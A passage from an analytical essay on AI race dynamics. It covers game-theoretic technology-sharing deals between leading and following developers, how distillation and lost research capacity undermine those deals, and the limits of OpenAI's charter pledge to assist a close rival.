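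In a deal to share technology, the leader is guaranteed to win and avoids the risk of accidents from the follower's research, while the follower gets tested technology without paying for the research. Cash payments would work less well, because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the follower to threaten it. Sharing knowledge lets the follower keep up, so it can still punish a leader that cheats. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

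The leader and the follower often accept the deal only if the gap between them is the right size. In one example, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader three or more discoveries ahead refuses to share because it expects to win anyway. Both accept only when the gap is two discoveries. If the immediate benefits of AI research are small, a very large gap also prevents a race, because the follower has so little chance of winning that it accepts a deal or gives up without one. If the benefits are very large, no gap makes a deal possible.

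Imitation weakens this proposal in a way their model leaves out. A follower that can already distil the leader's models has less reason to give up anything for access to the leader's knowledge. Effective defences against distillation would give the leader something to trade, so a government might first make unauthorised copying hard and then offer access to followers that accepted limits and inspections.

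A more serious difficulty is that the follower must stay able to race. If it did no research for several years, it could lose the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal described, along with the staff who knew how to train frontier models. Its threat to resume racing would become less believable each year, and the leader would have less reason to keep sharing. A workable deal would probably have to let the follower continue some research, and inspectors would need to tell that research apart from the kind it had given up.

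In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It described a typical condition for doing so as a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The leader could then slow down without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that shares its values and is close to AGI, and to help it instead, has obvious weaknesses. OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions, and it has strong commercial reasons to decide that none does. When Google took the lead in late 2025, OpenAI declared a code red. This did not break the charter, because leading on benchmarks is far from having an even chance of building AGI within two years. But it shows how unnatural it would be for a company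 with investors and customers to help a rival that had just beaten it. Even if one follower did withdraw, the leader would gain little time if other companies were just as close behind.
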